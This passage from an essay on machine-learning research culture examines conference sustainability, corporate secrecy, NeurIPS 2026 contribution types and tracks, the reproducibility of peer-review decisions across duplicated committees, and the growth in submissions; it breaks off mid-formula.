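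### The case that conferences cannot go on like this

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, argue that the big conferences have grown too large to serve their purpose. They estimate that the average AI professor now publishes more than 4.5 papers a year, over twice as many as a decade ago. Much work is out of date by the time its authors present it. They calculate that flights for 3,836 first authors to NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver released 8,254 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the city emits in a day. They also analysed 405 threads about conferences on a Reddit forum and classed 71 per cent as negative, with 35 per cent containing words related to mental health.

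Some of these figures are much stronger evidence than others. The flight estimate is, if anything, too low, because more than 13,000 people attended. The publication rate is the number of papers per professor, so it rises when a professor takes on more students, even if no individual writes more. The forum threads are weak evidence about researchers in general, because people with a grievance are more likely to start one, and a program that counts emotional words can easily misclassify them.

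Chen and colleagues would separate the jobs that a conference now combines. A single worldwide system would review papers all year, people would present them at regional meetings of 50 to 200, and an online network would connect the meetings. The attendees of NeurIPS 2024 would fill 67 meetings of 200 people. NeurIPS's three sites are a small step in that direction, though it still reviews all main-track papers together and has one deadline.

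Year-round review would relieve the rush, and TMLR shows that it can work, but it would not produce more reviewers. TMLR's reviewer pool shrank from 2,098 to 2,026 in 2024, while the number of papers it published rose by about two thirds, and its action editors complained that responsive reviewers were hard to find. Some conferences have begun to limit submissions instead.

### Whether secret work can be research

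In May 2024 Elon Musk advertised jobs at his company xAI on X and promised a rigorous pursuit of the truth. LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked him as an employer. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk told him to try harder.

LeCun then explained why he had answered with a number of papers. "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science," he wrote. He argued that research has to be correct and reproducible to qualify as science, so researchers must describe it in enough detail and reviewers must check it. Otherwise, he said, people easily fool themselves into thinking that they have achieved something.

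After many engineers and company researchers objected, LeCun clarified that he did not require a doctorate, or acceptance by a journal or conference. A preprint would be enough, and so would a clear explanation on a website with public code. This position drops most of the fourth view and keeps only the requirement that other people can examine the work. Even in his original sentence, LeCun accepted that someone can do *research* without publishing it, and denied only that the result was science.

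The history of RSA encryption supports the distinction. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. The agency kept it secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered it independently in 1977 and published it, and cryptographers built on their version. Cocks had certainly done research, and his colleagues could check it, but until 1997 nobody outside the intelligence agencies could learn from it, so others had to do the work again.

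Companies have become more secretive about language models in recent years. OpenAI's prize-winning 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. The company's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 100 pages but left out the size, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. A technical report looks like a paper, but the company decides what goes into it and no outside reviewer can insist on more. Some companies still include a great deal, and an outsider can learn more from DeepSeek's report on V4 than from many papers that passed review.

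Google DeepMind, long known for publishing freely, also tightened its rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that authors had to convince several staff members before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and competitors used its design to build their own language models. The company replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but the commercial motive it described is an ordinary one.

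If acceptance by outside peers made work research, a company's lawyers and managers would decide which of its experiments were research whenever they decided what could be published. It makes more sense to say that secret work can be research, but outsiders lack the evidence to judge it. Colleagues inside the company may know that a result is sound, but everyone else has only the company's word. That is weak evidence in machine learning, where so many published gains disappeared once somebody tuned the baseline.

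### A model in *Nature* and an optimizer on a blog

DeepSeek's R1 shows what peer review can add to work that is already public. R1 is a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers instead of giving it many human solutions to imitate. The company released the model's weights and a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised paper that September, after eight reviewers had examined it. *Nature*'s news report suggested that R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review, although NeurIPS had reviewed the GPT-3 paper five years earlier.

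The reviewers got DeepSeek to describe its training data more fully, add information on safety and tone down language that made the model sound human. The published version also gave a cost of $294,000 for the reinforcement learning, on top of about $6 million for the base model R1 was built on. *Nature* printed the reviews and DeepSeek's answers alongside the paper. All this made the work easier to judge. But other laboratories had been studying and copying R1's method since January, and it would be odd to say that the work they were building on only became research later in the year.

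Muon, the optimizer that DeepSeek used for V4, became known without any reviewed paper about it. Keller Jordan, a researcher then outside the big companies, introduced it in the autumn of 2024 and described it with several collaborators in a blog post that December. In most layers a model's parameters form a table, or matrix, and so do the adjustments that an optimizer makes to them. Any such matrix G can be written as

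G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain a set of directions and S says how strongly the adjustment pushes in each. Jordan noticed that a few directions usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon scales the matrix down until no strength is above 1 and then repeats a simple formula five times:

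X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

This turns each strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ without changing the directions. If one direction starts with a strength of 1 and another with 0.1, after five rounds their strengths are about 0.70 and 0.71.

Jordan's evidence for Muon was a set of speed records. In one public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in the shortest time on the same eight chips, and Muon improved the record speed by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the record time for training an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 3.3 seconds to 2.6. Jordan thought this kind of evidence better than a paper, and later said he saw no connection between publishing good-looking results for an optimizer and having one that works. A paper that compares a new method with a badly tuned baseline may get past reviewers.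 In a contest, the baseline is the current record, which other people have already tried hard to improve, and anyone can beat a badly tuned record by tuning it better.

The argument is good for small models, where an attempt costs little and many people compete, but weaker for large ones. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon, modified to work at scale, needed only about half the computation of the usual optimizer. It then used a version of Muon to train a trillion-parameter model. Wen, Hall and colleagues, however, had found that the advantage of new optimizers shrinks as models grow. Speed contests don't settle that disagreement because hardly anyone can afford to enter one at that size.

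Peers did accept Muon, in the sense that they tested it, changed it and used it for expensive training runs. Peer-reviewed work on it followed, including *On the Convergence Analysis of Muon*, one of the 64 TMLR papers at NeurIPS 2026. Muon's inventor had announced the optimizer on a blog, so a strict version of the fourth view would count the analysis as research but not the invention.

A rejection from NeurIPS would not show that the language-model team had failed to do research. The same paper might pass at TMLR, where reviewers would ask for repeated runs and a well-tuned baseline but could not object that two points are too few. The team could also post the method and code for others to try. If the company allows none of this, the team may still have learned something new, but people outside the company have no reason to give the team credit.

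## How conferences now sort different kinds of contribution

If the language-model team submitted its two-point gain to NeurIPS, it would have to choose one of the main track's five contribution types, which were new in 2026. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper, but NeurIPS asks them to interpret the criteria differently for each type. Nobody can change the type after submission, and the organisers desk-reject any paper submitted under two types at once.

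### The five types

In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS tells reviewers to look for the following.

| Type | Main contribution | Evidence | Significance | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No definition; most papers should fall here | Theory or experiments that support the claims | Others will use it or build on it, it does a difficult task better, or it advances understanding | A new method, or new insight into existing ones |
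| Theory | Analysis and proofs | Sound proofs and appropriate assumptions; experiments are optional | A useful new definition or framework, or progress on a known problem | A new proof technique, tools from another discipline, or a new way to define a problem |
| Use-Inspired | An approach to a specific real-world application | A real need, with methods, data and measures that suit it | Value for the application and for machine learning | A new combination of known methods, or a new framing of the problem |
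| Concept and Feasibility | A highly novel idea, too broad to validate in one paper | Strong support, though not for the idea's full scope | Potential to change practice or understanding substantially | High bar: the idea must change how people approach a problem |
| Negative Results | Understanding of a negative result | Careful experiments or proofs that go deeper than a failed trial | High bar: the result must change how researchers treat an important question | High bar: the result must contradict a popular belief |

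The significance questions for General papers cover three of the four views of research. A paper can be significant because it does a difficult task better than earlier work, advances understanding, or offers something other people will use, and the guidelines do not rank these.

The Theory category mainly exempts papers from having to include experiments. A new algorithm in a Theory paper need not beat the best existing one, and any experiments can just illustrate the mathematics. Reviewers should still ask whether the assumptions are appropriate, since inappropriate assumptions were the problem with the theorem about Adam.

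The Use-Inspired category comes close to Pasteur's quadrant in Stokes's scheme, because a paper must serve a practical need and teach machine-learning researchers something. The need must come from people outside NeurIPS, so authors may not invent one to show off a method. Reviewers should welcome unfamiliar datasets and expect comparisons with the methods practitioners already use, including those that don't use machine learning. In 2012, Wagstaff had asked for this kind of contact with the original problem. Besides producing something useful, authors who apply an existing method must analyse why their choices worked or failed.

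### Why two types carry a higher bar

The reasons for the higher bar seem to differ. A Concept and Feasibility paper proposes more than it can test, so reviewers have to take part of it on trust, and only an important idea justifies that. One of NeurIPS's examples is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a design in which groups of artificial neurons determine where their output goes. "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" tested the design mainly on handwritten digits and explicitly left other tasks for later. Another example is stochastic variational inference, a 2013 method for approximate statistical analysis of large datasets, which nobody could have tried on every model it applies to. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks would probably fit this category too.

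Reviewers of such papers have to predict whether other researchers will adopt the ideas. Stochastic variational inference became a standard tool, but capsule networks never replaced ordinary neural networks. The guidelines limit the risk of a wrong prediction by requiring strong support for whatever a paper claims, and they leave ideas with only partial support to workshops.

Conferences need to filter negative results because failures are so common. A team that tries 20 ideas and succeeds with one has 19 negative results, most of which would interest nobody else. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line, cannot handle a curved boundary. The result is rigorous and important, but it would not surprise any expert. The OECD is more lenient about failures, but unlike a conference, it does not have to select papers for thousands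 of readers.

A paper reporting a negative result doesn't have to offer a remedy. The organisers' example is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). At the time, most researchers thought that neural networks did well on new examples for the same reasons as simpler models, which either cannot fit every pattern or have a penalty that discourages them from doing so. The paper used experiments and theory to argue that these reasons could not explain the networks' success, and it only speculated about what could.

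Some of the refutations that Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to publish would fit this type, but not all. Musgrave and colleagues' study of metric learning would fit because it contradicted a popular belief. Jordan's discovery of one badly tuned baseline contradicted only one paper, so reviewers might not find it important or surprising enough.

### Where the organisers draw the boundaries

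NeurIPS uses the label General for both large built systems and studies of how networks behave. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced a program that outlines objects in images, together with a dataset for training it. The paper is General rather than part of the track for evaluations and datasets because the program is its main contribution. It isn't Use-Inspired either, because the program's inventors did not design or test it for any particular use, though many people could use it. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), an experimental study of small networks cut out of larger ones, is also General because its contribution is not theoretical, although it bears on theory.

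*Estimating Canopy Height at Scale* (2024) uses machine learning to measure the height of forests. Its core models are not new, but it analyses what makes the problem and the data unusual and introduces a new loss designed to suit them, which is enough to qualify as Use-Inspired. The organisers' other example is a paper on a program that imitates a global climate model. The paper uses only one dataset, but the dataset is well chosen, and the program is compared with models from physics as well as machine learning. A reviewer used to standard benchmarks might have objected to both papers.

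*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) is harder to categorize. It defines fairness as treating similar people similarly and provides an algorithm. It could qualify as Theory, since a new definition counts as a significant theoretical contribution under the guidelines, or as General because of the algorithm. NeurIPS recommends the evaluations track because the main contribution is a new measure of fairness. Yet it puts another theoretical paper on fairness under Negative Results. That paper proves that risk scores cannot in general satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Both decisions follow the rule that a paper's main contribution determines its category, but the rule includes no method for identifying that contribution.

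When the right track is unclear, NeurIPS (2026) advises authors to choose based on how they want reviewers to evaluate the paper. Suppose researchers test language models on legal tasks and ask lawyers to assess the answers. If the tests and the findings about reliability are the main contribution, the paper can go to the evaluations track. If the tests serve to justify a new model that reasons better about law, the paper can go to the main track as Use-Inspired. Because much of the experimental work could be the same in both papers, authors have some freedom to choose the standard that suits them, but they must accept the consequences of a poor choice.

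### From datasets to evaluations

NeurIPS founded the Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 for work that often didn't fit among papers about algorithms. Submissions doubled every year at first and reached 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS. The 2025 increase was about 10 per cent, while the main track grew by 38 per cent. New datasets were introduced in 84 per cent of the papers the track accepted in 2025.

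Papers in the NeurIPS datasets track can still be judged by the standards of the main track. In a survey of 851 authors after the 2025 decisions, a quarter thought the reviews needed improvement, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. Of the 155 reviewers who answered, 11 per cent had judged papers without looking directly at the datasets. This may be partly because NeurIPS has combined recruitment for the two tracks. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, an area chair describes being unexpectedly assigned to the datasets track many years after last working on datasets. That is only one case, but the organisers also say they need reviewers with a wider range of expertise.

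In 2026 the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS explained that the choice of what to measure, and under which assumptions, often affects the conclusions as much as the model's design. The track now treats evaluation as a subject of scientific study and defines it to include audits, user studies and metrics as well as benchmarks. Submissions do not have to introduce a model or beat a baseline. Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test sets would fit the track, as would Singh and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena. The language-model team could also submit a study of how often the best of 20 training runs produces a false gain.

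Under the new scope, people who build datasets must explain which claims their data can support and under what assumptions. Releasing a large collection of data is no longer enough. If the data are for training, NeurIPS also wants a demonstration that they improve a model's results.

NeurIPS aims to review these papers as strictly as those in the main track, and it publishes both in the same proceedings. Authors must now hide their names unless their data would reveal who they are. If the main contribution is a tool or other program that people can run, they must also supply the code.

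The track has its own eight contribution types, five for evaluations and three for datasets. Reviewers of a software tool, for instance, ask whether other people can install and extend it. Reviewers of a replication or an audit ask whether it gives new insight into an existing evaluation, so the track might accept some critiques that are not surprising enough for Negative Results. NeurIPS tells reviewers to treat the type as a guide "rather than a rigid label". That seems wiser than the main track's instruction to judge a paper by the type its authors chose, because many papers make more than one contribution.

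### Opinions and journal papers

NeurIPS opened its track for position papers in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) reports that it received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 that remained after withdrawals and desk rejections, or about 8 per cent, a third of the main track's rate. The organisers had wanted to give each accepted paper more attention, but people complained that the track was too exclusive, and they recommended a higher rate for future years. In 2026 NeurIPS received 969 position papers and desk-rejected 178 of them after a check for AI-written text, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026) in *NeurIPS 2026*, a review of the conference published by the company Nebius.

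NeurIPS wanted position papers to offer new perspectives and research directions. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to classify the 191 submissions they could obtain from the two conferences. Of these, 143 proposed changes to an existing practice, such as a benchmark, and only 33 proposed a new direction. A person who classified the papers independently agreed with the model on 81 per cent of them, and papers about existing practice would still be the majority even if the model had made many mistakes. Most withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are not public, so the full set of submissions may have looked different.

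On a ten-point scale, papers proposing new directions averaged 6.29 and papers proposing changes to existing practice averaged 6.24. These scores do not support Yang and colleagues' suspicion that reviewers prefer criticism of existing practice because it is easier to check than a claim about where the field should go. Calling for new directions still did not produce many such papers, perhaps because authors expect reviewers to have that preference or find criticism easier to write. The organisers of the main track may have the same experience with Concept and Feasibility.

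The journal track sorts papers by where they have already passed peer review, not by what they contribute. NeurIPS runs it to give journal papers a larger audience and to bring machine learning and statistics closer. Another official track in 2026 presents papers from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, whose participants check published results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced 16 of these papers. Sokolov and Kogan count 7,896 in the main track, so checking published results is still a very small part of the conference.

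### Fairer standards or new ranks

The contribution types protect authors from some objections that had little to do with the merits of their work. Reviewers should not mark down a Theory paper for having no experiments, or a Use-Inspired paper for using a familiar model. But papers that report negative results or propose bold ideas must meet a higher bar to get this protection. Somebody with a sound but modest negative result might do better to submit it as General, where new insight into an existing method counts as original. The Negative Results label could then become a mark of distinction for a few spectacular failures. The Use-Inspired label could instead count against a paper if hiring committees took it to mean that the work was not original enough for General.

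The first awards under the new rules give no sign of such a ranking. In December 2026 NeurIPS (2026) gave awards to six main-track papers but did not state their contribution types. Three are plainly theoretical. A fourth helps ecologists decide which automatically recorded photographs and sounds an expert should check, and would fit the Use-Inspired type. Papers in the evaluations track won three awards, although in 2025 the track had received less than a tenth as many submissions as the main track. But the program chairs picked the six main-track winners from about 85 candidates, most of which already had high scores, so the awards reveal little about how reviewers treat an ordinary paper.

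The General type is a more serious weakness. NeurIPS defines the other four types by their main contribution, but describes General only as the type that most papers will fall into. If most papers do, the scheme changes little for most authors. The language-model team would have to choose General, since its paper has no proof, no particular application and no radical idea. One reviewer could cite the guidelines to accept the gain from 71 to 73 as a better way of doing a difficult task, and another could cite them to object that it adds nothing to understanding.

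NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors chose each type, or how their papers fared. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) gives a total of 30,709 submissions for 2026, which implies a main-track acceptance rate of about 26 per cent, close to the previous year's 24.5 per cent. Separate rates for each type would be useful but hard to interpret. If reviewers accepted only 10 per cent of Negative Results papers, they might be enforcing the high bar, or authors might be using the type for weak papers. NeurIPS could find out more by having two groups of reviewers assess the same sample of papers, one using the instructions for each paper's own type and the other using those for General, and comparing their decisions.

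## Whether acceptance identifies good research

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS asked two separate committees to judge the same papers. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If research is defined as work that peers have accepted, then luck decides in many cases whether a paper counts as research.

### Two committees for the same papers

In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on 25.9 per cent of the 166 that completed the process, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs that year, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random for the experiment. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors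 replied to each committee separately, and a paper got in if either committee accepted it. Before the results arrived, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20.

The 2021 program chairs ran a larger version, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated a tenth of the 9,122 submissions and gave each copy its own area chair and reviewers, who did not know about the experiment. The results cover the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews.

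| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Same share expected by chance | 75% | 77% |

The committees in 2021 accepted 22.7 per cent of papers on average. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent, of all papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. Their decisions can be described as disagreement on a quarter of all papers or on half of the accepted ones. The first figure is lower because it includes the rejected papers, which are most of the submissions and on which the committees mostly agreed.

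The 2014 sample was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38 and 64 per cent of the accepted papers, so the two experiments are consistent with a moderate change as the conference grew. The 2021 figure also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews as cases of agreement. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that, without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent.

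Some split decisions were close calls rather than real disputes. The chairs responsible for 99 of the 203 split papers answered a survey. In 48 per cent of their answers they called the paper borderline, in 45 per cent they stood by their own committee, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

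The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that greater selectivity would probably make a conference's decisions more arbitrary.

Some authors replied only to the committee that had given them better scores, which could have led the two committees to different decisions. This happened with 50 papers, but only two of them were accepted, so it explains very few of the disagreements.

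### The arithmetic of noisy reviews

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* uses the 2014 experiment to estimate how noisy a single review is. In its model,

score = quality + noise

where quality is whatever all reviewers' judgments of a paper have in common, and noise is particular to one review. Quality has a variance of 1 across papers, and noise has a variance of 2.45. Averaging n reviews leaves the quality unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by n. The correlation between the averages of two independent sets of n reviews is therefore

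r = 1 / (1 + 2.45/n)

A correlation of 0 would mean that the two averages were unrelated, and 1 that they always rose and fell together. With three reviews in each set, r is 1/(1 + 0.817), or 0.55. The figure of 2.45 was chosen so that r would match the correlation Cortes and Lawrence found between their committees. When the simulated conference judged the same papers again with new reviewers, it accepted 50.5 per cent of those it had accepted the first time, close to the results of both experiments. This is a better test of the model, because the model was not fitted to that number.

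With eight reviews in each set, r rises to 0.77. The next table shows the model's results for a conference that accepts the top quarter of papers by average score.

| Paper's position in true quality | Chance of acceptance, three reviews | Chance of acceptance, eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 99% of submissions | 94% | over 99% |
| Better than 90% | 66% | 82% |
| Better than 75%, exactly at the line | 40% | 43% |
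| Better than 50% | 16% | 8% |
| Better than 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The average of three reviews typically differs from a paper's quality by about 0.9. A paper better than 99 per cent of submissions is 1.65 above the accept line in quality, so bad luck seldom gets it rejected. A paper better than 60 per cent is only 0.42 below the line, so ordinary luck can easily get it accepted. If the language-model team's paper were exactly at the line, its chance of acceptance would be 40 per cent. The chance is below 50 per cent because more papers are below the line than above it, and some of the papers below get lucky, which raises the score that every paper needs.

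Eight reviews per paper would help good papers slightly above the acceptance threshold, but would hardly help those at it. A second committee would then accept about 65 per cent of the papers the first had accepted, instead of half. At two hours per review, eight reviews for each submission to NeurIPS 2026 would have taken about 490,000 hours, compared with 184,000 for three.

Cortes and Lawrence had estimated the noise differently, by adjusting some 6,000 scores for each reviewer's general harshness. They concluded that about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. But noise that small would make the averages of three reviews correlate at 0.75, well above the correlation they observed. One likely reason, which Huang raises about similar estimates for ICLR, is that reviewers move their scores closer together during discussion. The estimate then counts this convergence as agreement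 about quality.

### Agreement and correctness

Reviewers who agree can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, so their decisions match perfectly but are worthless. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better that they make different ones, since a type of paper that every reviewer misjudges would never get in.

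The noise model has the same limitation, because it counts any taste that all reviewers share as quality. If every reviewer mistook equations for depth, as Lipton's colleague expected, committees would agree more often and choose worse papers. A second committee that trusted the same tables might well have accepted the metric-learning papers whose gains later disappeared. *APRES* (2026) found that AI reviewers agree with one another more than the NeurIPS committees did, but that agreement does not make them better judges.

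A test of correctness needs evidence from outside the review. Cortes and Lawrence used citations counted seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

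Accepted papers' review scores barely predicted how often other researchers cited the papers. This is limited evidence against reviewers, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations also measure influence more than correctness, so a sound paper may get few.

### Estimates since 2021

No conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. In October 2026 Huang described the two NeurIPS trials as the only direct measurements, and a month later *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) called for ICLR to run a trial. Researchers have instead had to estimate the noise from ICLR's public scores.

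Huang analysed 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that a new set of reviewers would change 20 to 25 per cent of decisions, with no reliable trend over time. The true figure may be higher, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviews per paper, it predicted 21.9 per cent disagreement and the actual figure was 26.6 per cent.

Arbuzov and colleagues modelled the scores that reviewers gave before any discussion, and found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027. They then simulated a conference that accepts 32 per cent of papers on these scores alone. It rejected one in eight of the papers in the top tenth with the 2023 scores, and one in four with the 2027 scores.

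Careless reviewing does not seem to be the cause, at least up to 2025. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but they gave fewer high scores, so more papers scored close to the acceptance cutoff. For 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues mainly blame a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. In their simulation, with three reviews on a four-point scale, about a fifth of papers tied at the cutoff score.

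The two studies are compatible, because Huang used scores from after the discussion, and Arbuzov and colleagues found no trend in those either. Discussion makes reviewers' scores more alike. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. But at NeurIPS in 2021, reviewers moved toward colleagues on their own committee without bringing the two committees closer, and the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

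### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer does, but they are biased. In a 2021 survey described by Beygelzimer and colleagues, the typical author estimated a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70 per cent, when the real rate was about 26 per cent. An author who has to rank several papers can't call all of them excellent. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore asked authors with more than one submission to ICML 2023 to rank them, and published the results in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*. They promised that the rankings would not affect any decision, and collected 1,342 of them, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions.

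They combined the rankings with the review scores using the Isotonic Mechanism, which changes the scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's order. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author considers the third better than the second. The method replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

To test the adjustment, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score, and checked how well the result predicted the average score from the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by about 21 per cent, but this is an improvement only in predicting what other reviewers think. Su and colleagues say that their "ground truth" is the score a very large panel would give, which need not be the paper's actual merit.

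A follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), compared the rankings with citations over 16 months. It found that papers their authors ranked first received on average twice as many citations as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 7 had been rejected by ICML.

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. The evidence is convincing for rejected papers, where authors' favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4. When the same papers were sorted by final review score, the higher-scoring group averaged 10.0 and the lower-scoring group 9.2. Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage depends heavily on a few very popular ones, including a paper with 979 citations that reviewers had scored below its authors'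 other work. The 75th percentile, which such outliers barely affect, was 21 citations for the higher group and 15 for the lower, whether papers were sorted by authors' rankings or by review scores. Authors may also promote their favourite papers more, which would earn those papers extra citations.

The debate that followed was mostly about what authors would do if their rankings counted. Suppose a conference accepts papers that score at least 6, and an author has one with 8 and one with 5. If the author ranks them honestly, the scores don't change and one paper gets in. If the author claims that the weaker paper is better, the method gives both 6.5, and both get in. A lab head might also favour the paper of a student who needs a job. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, point out that large conferences recur every year, so authors could learn which tricks work. They also object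 that authors with one submission have nothing to rank, and suggest using each reviewer's ranking of the papers they reviewed instead. In their simulations, this reduced errors when some reviewers were harsher than others, but slightly increased them when all were equally strict.

In their *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that authors may behave strategically. They mainly want to use the adjusted scores to show area chairs which papers need a closer look, not to accept or reject papers automatically. They reply to the fairness objection that 77 per cent of papers at ICML 2023 had at least one author with several submissions. ICML 2026 has since used adjusted scores in its decisions as part of a randomised experiment, which should give the first good evidence of how authors rank their own papers when the rankings can affect the outcome.

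### What one acceptance is worth

The best argument for peer review is that it filters out weak work. In the noise model, a paper from the bottom half of submissions has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, and only about one in ten accepted papers comes from that half. Reviewers also find faulty proofs and missing comparisons, as they did in 2021, and can get authors to fix them. It is harder to tell how often this improves a paper, since public scores don't show whether a reviewer changed a rating because the paper got better.

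Review also helps people who cannot judge the work themselves. Some researchers would abandon review and let readers decide, using social media and the popularity of the code. Su and colleagues reply in the *Rejoinder* that an average reader can't reliably evaluate every new paper without some filter. Acceptance is a useful filter for a reader choosing among thousands of papers. In the noise model, it raises the chance that a submission belongs in the top quarter from 25 to 63 per cent, while rejection lowers it to 12 per cent.

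An acceptance is much weaker evidence about a person. Suppose one researcher's papers each have a 30 per cent chance of acceptance and another's have a 20 per cent chance. If an employer thinks a job applicant is equally likely to be either of them, and then learns that the applicant submitted one paper and had it accepted, the chance that the applicant is the stronger researcher rises to only 60 per cent. If both researchers submit ten papers, the weaker one will have at least as many acceptances as the stronger one about 40 per cent of the time.

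A list of publications also leaves out rejections. A paper of exactly average quality has a 16 per cent chance of acceptance at each conference, so an author who submits it to four, with new reviewers each time, has about an even chance of getting it in somewhere. Resubmitting will rarely get a very bad paper accepted, but an average paper accepted after several attempts looks the same on a CV as one accepted on the first.

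Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against judging researchers by how many papers they have at leading conferences. The count is least reliable when it covers too few papers for luck to average out, as it often does for people early in their careers and in company performance reviews that count a single year's acceptances. Employers who want better evidence can read the papers and, at NeurIPS and ICLR, the reviews, which may show whether the reviewers checked the baseline or merely liked the idea.

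## Who publishes, and whether conferences should limit who may submit

Universities and employers count acceptances, however weak that evidence is, so people have a reason to submit more papers. In *what is the purpose of acl conferences*, Reiter (2026) writes that many people need a set number of papers at good conferences to start a PhD, finish it, get a job or win a promotion. He suspects that these people account for much of the growth in submissions to the language-processing conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). He also sees no reason to review a paper for free when its main purpose is to improve somebody's CV.

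Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, then by 42 per cent to 30,709 in 2026. Submissions to ICLR rose from 11,603 for its 2025 conference to 19,525 for 2026. ICLR does not appear to have published a total for 2027, for which submissions closed in September, but Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 in a social media post, which included another researcher's claim that this was more than in all earlier years combined. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* cites a forecast of more than 60,000 from a report in *Nature*. Some of these papers will not be sent to reviewers.

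The number of reviewers has grown more slowly than the number of submissions. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions rose by 68 per cent, while its reviewers rose by only 18 per cent, to 21,674. Three reviews for each of 60,000 papers would mean 180,000 reviews, or about eight for each of those reviewers. Several conferences have therefore begun to limit submissions. How well a limit works depends partly on where the extra papers come from.

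### Where the extra papers come from

The number of papers can grow because more people write them or because each person writes more. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, separated these two causes for computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2010 and 2025. They counted each paper once and split the credit equally among its authors. Someone who wrote one paper alone and another with three colleagues therefore has 1 + 1/4, or 1.25, papers. Under this rule,

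P = A × Q

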